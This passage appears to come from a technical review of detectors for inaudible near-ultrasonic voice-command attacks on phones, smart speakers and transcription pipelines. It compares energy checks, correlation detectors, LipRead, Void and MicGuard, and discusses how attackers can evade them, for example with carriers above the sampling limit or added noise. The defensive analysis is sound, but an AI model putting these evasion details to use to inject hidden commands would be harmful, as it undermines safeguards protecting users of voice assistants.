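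The requirements for unprocessed sound are looser. According to a copy of the rules published by Unplugged, a phone company, the response between 7 and 22 kHz may be up to 30 dB above or below the response at middle frequencies. Two compliant phones could therefore differ by 60 dB, a factor of 1,000 in amplitude. A single threshold for all devices would miss attacks on some phones and flag harmless noise on others, so the procedure uses each device's own quiet level.

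Uploaded files may have lost their energy above 18 kHz before they arrive. Arp and colleagues put high-frequency tones into a music track and compressed it. MP3 at 320 kilobits per second kept frequencies up to 20 kHz, while 128 kilobits per second removed the near-ultrasonic tones entirely. On YouTube, the best stereo version of their test video reached only 18.5 kHz, but a mono version kept the full range from 18 to 20 kHz. These results are from 2017 and depend on the encoder, so they don't reliably show what a platform does today.

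### Which recorders keep the residue

The most direct evidence comes from Ling and colleagues, who recorded their near-ultrasonic signals on three devices. The near-ultrasonic energy was still visible in the spectrogram from a Redmi Note 12 phone, but not in those from an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision DS-VM1 microphone. The researchers attribute its absence to strong low-pass filtering in the front end.

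The attack worked on all three recorders. The target language model complied with 78% of the harmful prompts received through the iPhone or the Hikvision microphone, and 68% of those received through the Redmi. The check would therefore have had nothing to detect on the iPhone and the Hikvision microphone, where the attack succeeded most often.

Three devices are enough to prove that an empty high band doesn't mean a safe recording, but too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, finding that one of the three kept the band would be compatible with anything from 1% to 91% of recorders keeping it. The results also don't show that iPhones in general remove the band or that Redmi phones keep it. A phone's recording software can discard high frequencies too, so the same phone might behave differently with another app.

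Wider evidence suggests that many phones keep at least part of the band. Arp and colleagues placed five Android devices two metres from a television playing videos with added tones between 18 and 20 kHz. Averaged over the devices, nearly all the tones were detectable even at 5 dB below the soundtrack. Every device detected at least 60% of the tones, but a Fairphone had trouble near 18 kHz and one of two Nexus 7 tablets had trouble at 20 kHz. The researchers suspect differences between microphones, though other programs running on the devices may also have interfered with the analysis. If the microphones were responsible, testing one unit of a model doesn't show whether another unit will detect the same tones.

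Leighton and colleagues reproduce maps of high-frequency sound sources that members of the public found with their phones. Many of the peaks were between 17.8 and 22.4 kHz. This confirms that ordinary phones can record the band, but the maps included only recordings with a clear peak, so phones that filtered out the band would not have appeared. Leighton and colleagues attribute the phones' 24 kHz ceiling to sampling rather than the microphone, but the iPhone 14 Pro result shows that this isn't true of every phone.

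An older iPhone kept some near-ultrasound. Xia and colleagues tested their detector, which compares the high band with the recovered speech, on 300 recordings made for an iPhone XR. It separated 200 attacks from 100 spoken wake words without an error, which it could not have done if the phone had removed everything above 16 kHz. However, their carrier was at 16 kHz, so a filter that cut off at 18 kHz would have kept the carrier but left the 18–22 kHz band empty.

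None of this can replace testing the recorder itself. Android's *Near ultrasound tests* describes a simple test with two phones. The tester starts recording on one and quickly presses play on the other, which must be a device known to produce near-ultrasound. A laptop or conference microphone can be tested the same way, by playing a quiet 19 kHz tone and looking for it in a spectrogram of the recording. The recording should pass through the app and connection that people will use, since either may remove the tone.

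The program should have three possible results: energy found, no energy found, and band not available. A sharp drop in the average spectrum, with ordinary noise below some frequency and almost none above it, suggests that a filter or codec has removed the band. The band may have been removed even if there is no such drop, because electronics after the filter can add their own noise. If an operator knows that a device removes the band, the program should report "band not available" for all recordings from that device, no matter how quiet the band looks.

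### Four recordings

The table shows how the check handles four signals recorded at 48 kHz. The first three carry a command strong enough for the microphone to recover.

| Signal and recorder | Energy found at 18–22 kHz | Result | Command in the speech band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ultrasonic attack, recorder keeps the band | carrier, sideband or both | flagged | yes |
| Same attack, recorder filters the band | none | missed | yes |
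| Attack on a 25 kHz carrier | none, or a faint remnant | missed | yes |
| Harmless 19 kHz beacon, recorder keeps the band | beacon | false alarm | no |

The Redmi phone is an example of the recorder in the first row, and the iPhone 14 Pro of the one in the second. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in the second case, because the filter has left nothing to measure, and it would produce more false alarms on other devices.

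The 25 kHz carrier is above the Nyquist limit of 24 kHz, so the recording can't represent it, but some of the lower sideband might still appear. If the speech extends to 6 kHz, the sideband reaches down to 19 kHz. The part between 19 and 22 kHz comes from speech between 3 and 6 kHz, which is usually weak, and a 20 kHz filter removes most of it. If the speech is limited to 3 kHz, the sideband stops at 22 kHz, leaving nothing between 19 and 22 kHz.

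Poor filtering before sampling could change this result. The carrier would fold down to 23 kHz, just outside the screened band, and parts of the upper sideband would land inside it. An operator shouldn't count on such a fault. Recording at 96 kHz would raise the limit to 48 kHz, but this helps only if the microphone and its analogue filter pass the carrier.

The beacon and the attack in the first row both set off the alarm because they put a strong signal in a band that is usually quiet. The energy sum can't show that the beacon carries no speech.

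### Harmless sounds in the same band

Many everyday devices emit sound near 20 kHz. Acousticians often report levels in third-octave bands, and the band centred on 20 kHz runs from 17.8 to 22.4 kHz, almost exactly the range this section covers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kling and Cieslak, 2026) reports new measurements from Germany's national metrology institute, and Leighton and colleagues collected earlier ones.

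| Source | Frequency | Measured level | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-address systems | about 20 kHz | 43–82 dB | continuous tone |
| Device to drive away teenagers | 20 kHz band | 80 dB at 1.5 m | not given |
| Pest deterrent | 20 kHz band | 90 dB at 14 m | not given |
| Marten repellent | 20–60 kHz | 98 dB in the 20 kHz band, close to the device | changing |
| Electric hand dryer | all audible frequencies and above | about 80 dB in each third-octave band | steady noise |
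| Solar inverter | 16, 32 and 48 kHz | 78 dB at about 2 m, in the 16 kHz band | tones |

Public-address systems are probably the greatest nuisance for a screening program. European law requires operators to monitor emergency loudspeakers, and many systems produce a tone near 20 kHz as a by-product of this monitoring. In a shopping centre in Braunschweig, Kling and Cieslak found such loudspeakers every 3 to 5 metres along the public corridors and in individual shops, with levels of up to 78 dB. Any recorder there that preserves frequencies above 18 kHz could trigger the check all day. The building also had other ultrasonic sources, including automatic door sensors, air-conditioning equipment, anti-theft gates, displays and power supplies.

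A stricter level threshold won't separate these sounds from attacks. Ling and colleagues measured about 70 dB at one metre in their experiments, in the middle of the range for public-address tones. The level at the microphone also depends on distance, so a faint attack nearby can easily measure higher than a loud ceiling loudspeaker farther away.

The solar inverter's main tone is at 16 kHz and its next is at 32 kHz, so a check from 18 to 22 kHz does not flag it. Extending the check down to 16 kHz to include Xia and colleagues' carrier would also flag the inverter.

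Beacons seem to be less common, although the best survey is old. Arp and colleagues recorded in 35 shops in two European cities and found beacons from Shopkick, a shopping-rewards app, in four. They found none in about 140 hours of internet television from seven countries, but some of those channels had no sound above 18 kHz, so compression may have removed any beacons in the original broadcast. Lisnr, which sent messages to people at festivals and other events, switched between frequencies from 18.5 to 19.5 kHz and repeated its code continuously, so a persistence rule does not help against a beacon of this kind.

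Sounds from people and objects are usually shorter and cover a wider range of frequencies. Jingling keys can produce energy well above 20 kHz, and a sharp "s" spoken close to a microphone may reach the band above 18 kHz. No published study appears to measure how often either triggers the check. Both raise the level at 12 to 16 kHz, as a hand dryer does, while a near-ultrasonic command should leave that band almost unchanged. Comparing the two bands would remove many of these false alarms but could miss an attack during loud noise.

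To handle steady tones, the program can keep a separate quiet level for each frequency bin at each location. The loudspeaker tone in the shopping centre would then affect only the few bins around 20 kHz, and the program could still detect new energy in the others. An attacker might hide a carrier at the same frequency as the tone, but would still have to put the speech in neighbouring bins.

Harmless sources may not be steady. Scholkmann (2019), in *Exposure to High-Frequency Sound and Ultrasound in Public Places*, measured signals between 15.5 and 36 kHz at several places in Zurich. The signals differed from site to site, and some were amplitude-modulated, meaning their strength varied over time, as a speech carrier's does.

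Of the harmless sources, a privacy jammer is the hardest to tell from an attack. *NUSGuard* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary Bluetooth loudspeaker to stop smart devices from recording private conversations. It makes interfering noise from samples of the user's voice and puts it on a carrier at 17 kHz or above, transmitting only the upper sideband. Nearby microphones turn the signal back into babble that covers the conversation. The signal has the same structure as a near-ultrasonic attack, including the speech-shaped sideband.

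The jammer pauses when its owner says the wake word of an authorised assistant, so that assistant should rarely pick it up during a command. The jammer does not pause for a colleague's meeting recorder in the same room. If the recorder flags the jammer, a report of injected speech would be accurate, but a report of an attempted command would not.

### Flagging and filtering

Some designs filter out everything above 18 kHz instead of flagging it. This doesn't remove the command from a microphone recording, because the microphone has already demodulated it into the speech band.

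What the filter does remove is the evidence. If it runs before the energy measurement, the program will pass every near-ultrasonic attack.

Filtering is still worthwhile in some cases. It removes the words from an uploaded file whose speech has been shifted up in frequency, protects against a faulty resampler, and removes ultrasonic triggers before they reach a recogniser that works at 44.1 kHz. The program should measure the energy above 18 kHz and save the result before filtering and resampling the audio.

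The right response to a flag depends on the service. Rejecting all flagged audio would make a voice assistant useless in the Braunschweig shopping centre. The assistant could instead ask for a tap on the screen before it unlocks a door or sends money, and answer weather requests as usual. A transcription service can mark the words in flagged windows so that a later reviewer or language model doesn't treat them as instructions.

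The service should also keep the flagged passage at its original sampling rate, because a test that compares the residue with the recovered speech needs both. If the program keeps only the 16 kHz copy, nobody can repeat the measurement. Ten seconds of uncompressed 16-bit mono audio at 48 kHz takes up just under a megabyte.

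## Comparing the high band with the recovered speech

A 19 kHz beacon and a near-ultrasonic command can put the same amount of energy into the high band, but only the command also produces speech at lower frequencies. Xia and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It squares the high band in software, as the microphone did by accident, and compares the result with the speech in the recording. If the two match, the speech probably came from the high band.

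### The calculation

The program cuts the recording into windows of 40 milliseconds (1,920 samples at 48 kHz) and splits each one at 16 kHz with a low-pass and a high-pass filter. It squares the upper part, multiplies the result by the lower part and averages the product over the window:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\int s_b(t)\,s_p^2(t)\,dt$$

Here $s_b$ is the lower part, $s_p$ is the upper part and $T$ is the length of the window. The program reports an attack if $|R|$ exceeds 0.55. Speech programs usually use windows of 20 to 40 milliseconds, and Xia and colleagues chose 40 to capture low frequencies better.

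Anyone who programs this formula exactly as printed will be disappointed. $R$ grows with the loudness of the recording, so a fixed threshold means nothing until the program divides by the strength of both signals. The paper plots scores from 0 to 1, which implies some such scaling, but doesn't describe it. The standard version is

$$r = \frac{\sum b_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum b_i^2\,\sum q_i^2}}$$

where $b_i$ are the samples of the lower part and $q_i$ those of the squared upper part, after the program has removed its average and everything above the speech frequencies. A value of 1 means the two waveforms have the same shape, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the other upside down.

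The paper's attack has its carrier at exactly 16 kHz, so splitting the audio there with a low-pass filter leaves much of the carrier in the lower part. If the remaining carrier is ten times as strong as the recovered speech, $r$ cannot rise above about 0.1. It is safer to end the lower part at 8 kHz, the paper's upper limit for the recovered speech, and to start the upper part a little below 16 kHz.

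Squaring the high band, from 16 to 22 kHz, also produces new frequencies between 32 and 44 kHz. A recording sampled at 48 kHz can't represent these, so they fold back to between 4 and 16 kHz and partly overlap the speech. Resampling the high band to 96 kHz before squaring it avoids this.

### One tone, worked through

Suppose an attacker puts a 1 kHz tone on an 18 kHz carrier and sends only the upper sideband. The high band then contains equal tones at 18 and 19 kHz, and the microphone has added a weak 1 kHz tone to the recording. Squaring the high band gives

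$$s_p^2 = 1 + \cos(2\pi\,1000\,t) + \text{tones at 36, 37 and 38 kHz}$$

if each tone has a strength of 1. With the constant and the three high tones removed, a 1 kHz tone remains, and it rises and falls in step with the one in the lower part. The coefficient is 1.

Suppose a shop's beacon plays a steady 19 kHz tone while somebody whistles at 1 kHz. Squaring the beacon's signal gives a constant plus a 38 kHz tone, neither of which resembles the whistle, however loud the beacon is.

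| High band | Low band | Square of the high band, below 8 kHz | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack, 18 and 19 kHz | recovered tone, 1 kHz | 1 kHz | 1 |
| beacon, 19 kHz | whistle, 1 kHz | nothing | about 0 |
| beacon, 18.5 and 19.2 kHz together | whistle, 1 kHz | 700 Hz | about 0 |
| attack, but the recorder removed the high band | recovered tone, 1 kHz | noise only | about 0 |

If the program doesn't remove the constant and the high tones, the perfect attack in the top row scores only 0.47 and passes as harmless.

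If the two filters delay their outputs by different amounts, the waveforms will be misaligned. A difference of a quarter of a millisecond, or 12 samples at 48 kHz, reduces the coefficient for a 1 kHz tone to zero. The printed formula doesn't correct for this, so a program should use filters with equal delays or try a few small shifts and keep the best result. The threshold ignores the coefficient's sign because some microphones invert the recovered speech, which would give −1.

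A single window can match by coincidence. If the beacon's two tones were 1,010 Hz apart, the coefficient with the 1 kHz whistle could reach 0.76. A voice changes pitch constantly, so such a match would seldom last. But a program that listens all day checks 90,000 windows an hour, so it should wait for several matches close together before it reports anything. Xia and colleagues plot one score per recording but don't explain how they combined the windows.

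The privacy jammer described earlier would still set off this detector, because the microphone really does recover speech-like babble from it.

### The test on 300 recordings

Xia and colleagues recorded 300 wake words for an iPhone XR. A person spoke 100 of them from 5 centimetres away. The other 200 were hidden commands, 100 played by the iPhone's own loudspeaker and 100 played from 5 centimetres away by a Samsung Galaxy S9. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flagged all 200 hidden commands and none of the spoken wake words.

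They ran the detector as a simulation on these recordings, because none of the assistants available to them had open code or a suitable interface. The test therefore doesn't show whether the audio that reaches Siri's own software still has the high band. They call the method lightweight but give no processing time. The claim is easy to believe, since the calculation consists mostly of filtering and multiplying.

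Two features of the test strengthen the case for the detector. In the team's range measurements, a Galaxy S9 could reliably command an iPhone XR only from within 4 centimetres, so the recordings at 5 centimetres include attacks near the limit of what works. The spoken wake words were also a hard test. A voice that close to a microphone may put a little energy above 16 kHz, and the pulses of the vocal cords shape that energy as well as the lower frequencies, so the two bands could in principle match in natural speech. None of the 100 samples matched strongly enough to cross the threshold.

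However, the harmless recordings apparently contained no beacon, public-address tone or other strong sound above 16 kHz, so a plain energy threshold might have separated these 300 recordings just as well. The result shows that the comparison can recognise an attack on this phone. The comparison is preferred to an energy check because it is expected to ignore a beacon, but nobody tested that. A useful second test would play harmless near-ultrasound while people speak ordinary commands.

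The paper doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.55. If the researchers picked it after seeing the same 300 scores, new recordings would probably produce some errors. Even if they set it beforehand, zero false alarms in 100 recordings is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 3%.

### Can an attacker lower the score?

Xia and colleagues call their detector robust because they believe an attacker cannot reduce the similarity between the recovered speech and the software's square of the high band. The argument is strong, since an attacker who changes the transmitted signal changes both. Even the distortion matches, because it appears in both. Detectors that look for distortion in the speech band lack this advantage, because an attacker can choose a form of modulation that produces less distortion there.

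But the argument compares two ideal squares, and a real recording also contains ordinary room sound, which adds to the lower part without adding anything matching to the square of the high band. When this sound is as strong as the recovered command, a perfect match falls to 0.71, and when it is about 4 dB stronger, the score drops below 0.55. A recogniser often can't understand a command in that much noise either. However, noise outside the important speech frequencies, such as the rumble of traffic or an air conditioner, lowers the score but leaves the words clear. Calculating a separate coefficient for each of several frequency bands would limit the effect to the bands that contain the noise.

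Xia and colleagues seem to have tested the detector only in their usual quiet setting, with 30 dB of background noise. Their attacks often worked in 70 dB of noise, but the paper reports no detector scores at that level.

The microphone may also deviate from the square law, as the Nexus 7 tablet did when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Software that only squares the high band would not reproduce the tablet's extra tones, so the coefficient would fall.

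Losing the carrier does more harm than losing part of the sideband. With a carrier at 16 kHz, a recorder that cuts off at 18 kHz keeps the carrier and the speech frequencies up to 2 kHz, which is enough for a good match. With a carrier at 22 kHz and the sideband below it, a recorder that cuts off at 20 kHz loses the carrier and keeps only part of the sideband. Speech tones at 3 and 3.5 kHz would then be recorded at 19 and 18.5 kHz, and squaring the recording would produce a 500 Hz tone instead of the original pair. The coefficient for this example is at most about 0.33.

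Xia and colleagues preferred the 16 kHz carrier for most devices because many loudspeakers get steadily weaker above 19 kHz. The 22 kHz arrangement therefore mainly suits powerful loudspeakers. The energy check would still find the remaining sideband in that case, so a poor match should not cancel an energy flag unless the operator knows that the recorder passes the whole band.

### Recordings without the high band

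In their reply, Ling and colleagues call detectors of this type unreliable on ordinary recording devices because only one of the three devices in the recorder comparison described earlier, the Redmi phone, kept the near-ultrasonic energy. They accept that comparing the high band with the recovered speech could work in principle on that phone. They rely on spectrograms and report no scores from a working detector, but on the other two devices a detector would have had no high band to compare.

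The disagreement is over Xia and colleagues' argument that if an attack succeeds, the microphone must have picked up the near-ultrasound, so the device can use it for detection. The membrane and amplifier must have picked it up, but the recording may not contain it, because a filter after the parts that create the speech can remove it. Xia and colleagues assumed a filter at 20 kHz, which would leave most of their signal in place, but two of Ling and colleagues' three recorders filtered more severely.

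Xia and colleagues got their perfect score on an iPhone XR, which may have been a lucky choice. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MicGuard*, sent commands on a 32 kHz carrier to several devices and found a steady line at 16 kHz in 48 kHz recordings from an iPhone XR and two recording microphones. The line is the carrier, which was strong enough to get past the analogue filter's gradual cutoff and was then folded down by sampling ($48 - 32 = 16$). An iPhone 6s showed no such line. The iPhone XR therefore lets through at least some sound far above the band Xia and colleagues needed.

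The comparison works only if the sidebands survive along with the folded carrier, because the square of a steady tone is a constant and matches no speech. Liu and colleagues use the carrier's line only for a quick first check, because its presence depends on the device's filter and the power of the attack. They pass recordings without the line to a second detector.

Nobody appears to have published an independent repetition of the 300-recording test, on the iPhone XR or any other device. Until someone does, an operator has to test the method on each recorder it will be used with. If a recorder removes the high band, the coefficient compares speech with noise and is near zero, as it is for harmless speech. The program should therefore report "band not available" for such a recorder, as the energy check does.

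### Reaching the signal before the filter

The comparison would be much harder to defeat if the program received the sound before the filter removed anything. Zhang and colleagues proposed an early form of this in 2017. Their design adds a module before the low-pass filter. The module detects amplitude-modulated ultrasound, shifts it down to speech frequencies and subtracts it from the microphone's output. They expected no effect on normal use, because ordinary speech is not correlated with ultrasonic noise.

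Subtracting the hidden command requires more precision than detecting it. To weaken the command by 20 dB, the module has to match its amplitude to within 10%. Shifting the ultrasound down in frequency also produces a copy of the speech without the distortion that squaring added, so that distortion remains after subtraction. A device that only raises an alarm can tolerate both the amplitude mismatch and the remaining distortion. Zhang and colleagues propose the module but report no prototype.

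*Inaudible Voice Attack Cancellation* (Qian, 2018), a student course report, applies the same idea in software for devices with high sampling rates. The program separates the high and low bands, extracts the envelope of the high band (the outline of its changing strength) and subtracts the envelope's spectrum from that of the low band. It first fits a curve to measurements of the device's nonlinearity, which would help with microphones that don't follow the square law. Qian tested the scheme only in simulation.

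On hardware that lets ultrasound through, sampling at 96 kHz captures frequencies up to 48 kHz. That would cover most of the attacks in the 2017 experiments, which used carriers up to 42 kHz. The upper sideband of a 42 kHz carrier might be cut off at 48 kHz, but the carrier and the lower sideband are enough for the comparison.

Phone manufacturers may not need a new analogue circuit. Many phone microphones digitise sound inside their own package, at a million or more samples a second, and a later digital filter reduces the stream to 48 kHz. At the filtering stage, a manufacturer could take a second, wider-band copy of the stream and use it only for detection. These microphones are noisier above 20 kHz, so the noise might still hide weak residue. App developers and transcription services have no access to this stage.

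A separate listening device can pick up ultrasound that the smart speaker's filter removes from its own recording. *Watchdog* (2020) describes such a device for smart homes and tests its two-step detection algorithm in simulations and on a prototype. To compare the ultrasound with the speech in the smart speaker's recording, however, a program would have to align the two recordings closely. Sound takes a quarter of a millisecond to travel about 9 centimetres, and a misalignment of that size would reduce the correlation coefficient for a 1 kHz tone from 1 to zero.

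## Looking for distortion left in the speech band

When a recording has nothing above 18 kHz, the remaining evidence of a hidden command is in the speech itself. The squaring that recovers the speech also adds distortion in the form of the speech signal squared. Much of it lies below 8 kHz, so it can survive conversion to 16 kHz sampling. A detector for this distortion could work on recordings like those from the iPhone 14 Pro that Ling and colleagues tested, which had an empty high band, and on attacks with carriers far above 20 kHz. But the distortion is weaker than the speech and overlaps in frequency with ordinary voices and room noise, so it is much harder to recognise than a bright line at 19 kHz.

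### What squaring does to a voice

With two sidebands, the microphone's squared term leaves $v + \tfrac12 v^2$ and a constant, where $v$ is the speech and $B$ is set to 1. Suppose that $v$ is a tone at frequency $f$ whose strength $E(t)$ changes slowly, so that $v = E\cos(2\pi f t)$. Then

$$\tfrac12 v^2 = \tfrac14E^2(t) + \tfrac14E^2(t)\cos(4\pi f t)$$

The first term is a slow voltage that rises when the voice gets louder and falls in the pauses, and the second is a tone at twice the original frequency. Syllables come a few times a second, so most of the slow signal lies below 20 Hz.

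A real voice with a fundamental at 120 Hz has harmonics at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on. The sums and differences of these frequencies are also multiples of 120 Hz, so most of the distortion falls on existing harmonics and changes their relative strengths. Below 50 Hz, however, a voice has almost no energy, so the slow signal there is mixed only with background noise.

In 2018, Roy and colleagues considered and rejected a test that works backwards from the formula. The test would look for a signal $v$ such that $v + \tfrac12v^2$ gives the recorded waveform, then check whether a recogniser outputs the same words for $v$ and the recording. They rejected it because any such $v$ is a cleaner version of the recording, so the recogniser will output the same words whether or not there was an attack.

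### Altered harmonics

The first published detector looked for changes within the speech frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues compared a synthetic voice with the version a microphone recovered from a 25 kHz carrier, they saw differences between 500 and 1,000 Hz. Frequency doubling could explain this, since a voice often has much of its energy between 100 and 500 Hz, which doubling moves to between 200 and 1,000 Hz. According to Xia and colleagues, the defence proposed with SurfingAttack, the tabletop attack from 2020, uses the same range.

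To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had 12 synthetic voices say "Hey Siri". They recorded each voice twice, once played normally and once sent on an ultrasonic carrier, which gave 24 samples. They calculated 15 features of the waveform and spectrum for each sample, but the paper doesn't list them. They trained a support vector machine, a program that finds a boundary between two groups of examples, on five ordinary recordings and five ultrasonic attacks. It classified the other 14 samples correctly, seven of each kind.

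Using the same voices in both groups was a good choice, because the program could not succeed simply by telling a human from a synthesiser. But all the samples contained the same two words, and a program that misses about a third of attacks could still have caught all seven in the test. The ordinary and hidden versions also came from different loudspeakers, so the program may have learned to detect differences between those instead. The experiment shows that these recordings differed detectably, but it gives little evidence of how often the program would be right elsewhere.

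### A slow signal below 50 Hz

Measuring the energy below 50 Hz is simple, but Roy and colleagues found that it doesn't work well alone. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy in that range, and an attacker can weaken the trace by transmitting more quietly. In their experiments, the measurement caused too many false alarms when there was background noise or the attack signals were soft.

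They therefore combined it with a check on timing. The slow signal follows the loudness of the voice, whereas the hum of a fan does not. Their detector, LipRead, uses three features:

1. The power below 50 Hz. It grew with the loudness of the recovered speech in attacks, but stayed nearly flat in ordinary speech received at 50 to 80 dB SPL.
2. The correlation between the power below about 20 Hz and the power around the voice's fundamental frequency. The program tracks both over time and leaves out moments when the fundamental is weaker than average, because noise dominates there.
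3. The skew of the waveform, which is the ratio of its largest upward peaks to its largest downward ones. The square of the speech is never negative, so it pushes the waveform to one side. The program averages over the top 10% of peaks so that a single click doesn't decide the result.

The program treats the three values as the coordinates of a point and uses an ellipsoid as the boundary between attacks and ordinary speech. Roy and colleagues chose one ellipsoid from recordings to keep both missed attacks and false alarms low, and did not retrain it for each device or user.

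They recorded five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks, using Samsung S6 phones and separate microphone chips. The paper's introduction reports 97% precision and 98% recall against all the attacks, and its evaluation reports 98% and 99% when the attacker did not try to disguise the signal. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector caught, so it missed 1 to 2% of them. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that were really attacks, so if the samples were divided in the same proportion as the hours, the detector wrongly flagged about 3 to 4% of the human commands.

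Room noise mainly affected false alarms. The researchers played 130 household sounds at levels from 50 to 80 dB SPL while keeping the voice at 65 dB. Recall stayed close to 100%, but precision fell slightly at the highest noise levels.

Speaking very close to the microphone could cause a different problem. The puff of breath in a "p" or "b" produces strong low-frequency energy at the same time as the speech, so it might raise both the power and the correlation. Anyone who adopts this method should test it with close talkers, especially on headsets and phones.

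Short commands also give the detector few values to correlate. To separate 20 Hz from the fundamental of a deep voice, a program needs windows of at least 50 or 60 milliseconds, longer than the 21-millisecond windows that suit the energy check. A command of 0.77 seconds, the longest that reliably worked in the one-device form of Xia and colleagues' attack, contains only about a dozen non-overlapping windows of that length. LipRead will leave out some of these because it skips quieter moments, and a correlation over so few values can be high by chance.

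### Can an attacker remove the slow signal?

Roy and colleagues argue that any attempt to hide the slow signal exposes the attacker in another way. An attacker could try to cancel the slow signal in the microphone by playing its opposite from a loudspeaker at low frequencies. The two signals would have to match in strength and timing at the microphone, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel differently through a room, and the attacker doesn't know exactly how either will arrive.

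Adding noise is easier. It can hide the timing of the slow signal and lower the correlation, but it also raises the power below 50 Hz, which the detector measures separately. If an attacker weakens the noise to reduce that power, the correlation rises again.

The researchers tested this trade-off with 4,000 altered commands that still worked on the target devices. They added random noise to 3,500 of them and made more deliberate changes to the other 500, such as extra frequencies, phase distortion or added low-frequency sound. They compared the results with 450 words spoken by people at different volumes and in different accents and styles. Power and correlation separated most of the attacks from the human speech, but some were too close to tell apart, so the researchers added the skew measurement. In a later test with four kinds of added noise, the complete detector performed about as well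 as before.

This is good evidence that the evasions Roy and colleagues tried fail, but it doesn't prove that others would. They say they have no formal guarantee, because they could not find a mathematical model that covered both real speech and real noise. The cancelling signal they considered was a separate low-frequency sound, but Ling and colleagues have since reported that an attacker can compensate for the microphone's distortion in advance. Nobody appears to have published LipRead's scores on such signals.

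### Detecting a loudspeaker instead of a microphone fault

A hidden command always comes from a loudspeaker, so a detector that can tell loudspeakers from live people might catch it without looking for the squared term. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, mainly to detect replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the owner's voice to a phone or smart speaker.

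Void, their detector, measures how a voice's power is distributed over frequency. In one comparison, about 70% of a live voice's power lay below 1 kHz, while the same share of the power in a voice played by a phone's loudspeaker was spread up to about 4 kHz. Better loudspeakers produce a more natural distribution, so Void also examines the number and shape of the peaks at low frequencies. It calculates 97 features in total and passes them to a support vector machine. The calculation took about 0.035 seconds per sample in the researchers' tests.

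For the ultrasonic test, the researchers made 347 Alexa commands with Google's text-to-speech service, put them on a 21 kHz carrier and played them to an Echo Dot. Alexa recognized 311. The researchers saved these as M4A files, and Void flagged all of them. Void does not use anything above 15 kHz, so the carrier should not have helped it detect them.

However, the hidden commands were synthetic speech and the harmless examples came from live people, so the test doesn't show what Void reacted to. In another test, Void flagged 90.2% of synthetic voices that the researchers played through ordinary loudspeakers without ultrasound. A better comparison would use the same human recordings for both the ordinary and hidden versions.

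Void's low-frequency features are also too coarse to isolate the slow signal. With the paper's settings at 44.1 kHz sampling, each one covers about 108 Hz, so everything below 50 Hz shares a feature with the fundamental of many male voices. If Void responds to demodulation, it probably uses the overall shape of the speech spectrum.

Void's accuracy depends on the loudspeaker and the people in the training data. When it was trained on 20 men and one loudspeaker, then tested with 20 women and two other loudspeakers, its accuracy fell to 82.1%. It flagged only 81.1% of recordings from a Genelec studio loudspeaker. When the researchers adjusted the balance of replayed audio to imitate live speech, Void still caught 86.3 to 89.1% of it, depending on the method.

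False alarms are a more serious problem for a transcription service than these figures suggest. A voice from a loudspeaker is suspicious when it tries to unlock a phone, but normal in a meeting where some people have joined by video call. Void flagged 99.4% of samples played through a smart television. That is useful for a voice assistant that should ignore the television, but a nuisance for a service asked to transcribe a broadcast.

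### Learning what ordinary recordings look like

Zhang and colleagues, like the Void team, trained their program on examples of attacks. But different microphones distort sound in different ways, so a program may learn distortions specific to the devices in its training set. An alternative is to train it only on harmless speech and flag anything unlike that speech.

*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector called NormDetect. It compresses the spectrum of a recording into a small set of numbers, replaces that set with the most similar ones from a store built from ordinary speech, and rebuilds the spectrum from them. The rebuilt spectrum closely matches the original for ordinary speech but differs more for an attack, because the store contains nothing quite like the attack. The size of this difference is the detection score.

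The evaluation used 383,320 test samples from 24 smart devices. The average equal error rate was 2.23%, so at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector missed about one in 45 attacks and flagged about one in 45 harmless recordings. The average AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless recording, was 99.48%. Guessing would give 50%.

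Li and colleagues say that their model, NormDetect, is universal and doesn't rely on samples from particular devices. If so, the result covers devices that were not in the training data, which matters to an operator who doesn't know what devices its users have. But the 2024 *MicGuard* paper by Liu and colleagues lists NormDetect as requiring data from the device it protects. An operator can avoid relying on either description by testing the detector on recorders that weren't used to train it or set its threshold.

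MicGuard learned the features of ordinary speech from 2,438 clips in LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. After the quick check for a folded carrier, its second stage looks for disorder in the spectrum by dividing the spectrogram into small patches and calculating the entropy of each. Entropy is low when the energy is concentrated at a few frequencies and high when it is spread out. Clean speech has clear bands with gaps between them, and distortion partly fills the gaps. An image-recognition network turns the resulting map into a list of features, and the program measures how far these are from the features of the LibriSpeech clips.

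Liu and colleagues tested it on 16 phones, tablets, recorders and microphone modules. They collected 31,844 samples of ordinary speech from 20 people and 333,655 attack samples, which included laser attacks, electromagnetic attacks and ultrasound on carriers at 25, 32 and 40 kHz. For ultrasound, the AUC was between 97.86% and 99.64% on every device and at every power level. On an iPhone 14 it was at least 98.1%. In the worst noise condition, the average score for all attacks together fell to 95.9%.

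The test samples had a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which makes the study the best evidence so far that a detector can work without the high band. But the paper also reports that the carrier stage made detection faster, and that stage normally looks for lines at frequencies that a 16 kHz file can't contain. Some tests may therefore have used the original recordings. Accuracy on ultrasonic and laser attacks was still 98.87% without the carrier stage, so the result doesn't depend on that stage.

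It is less clear what the entropy measures. Liu and colleagues attribute the disorder to the wider effects of out-of-band signals on the microphone's circuits. They think the square of the speech, which LipRead depends on, is weak enough to ignore. In their main tests, the attacks came from equipment about 15 centimetres from the devices, whereas people spoke the harmless commands, so differences in noise or bandwidth could also have affected the entropy. The detector may be useful even if its explanation is wrong, but then nobody can predict which attacks it will miss.

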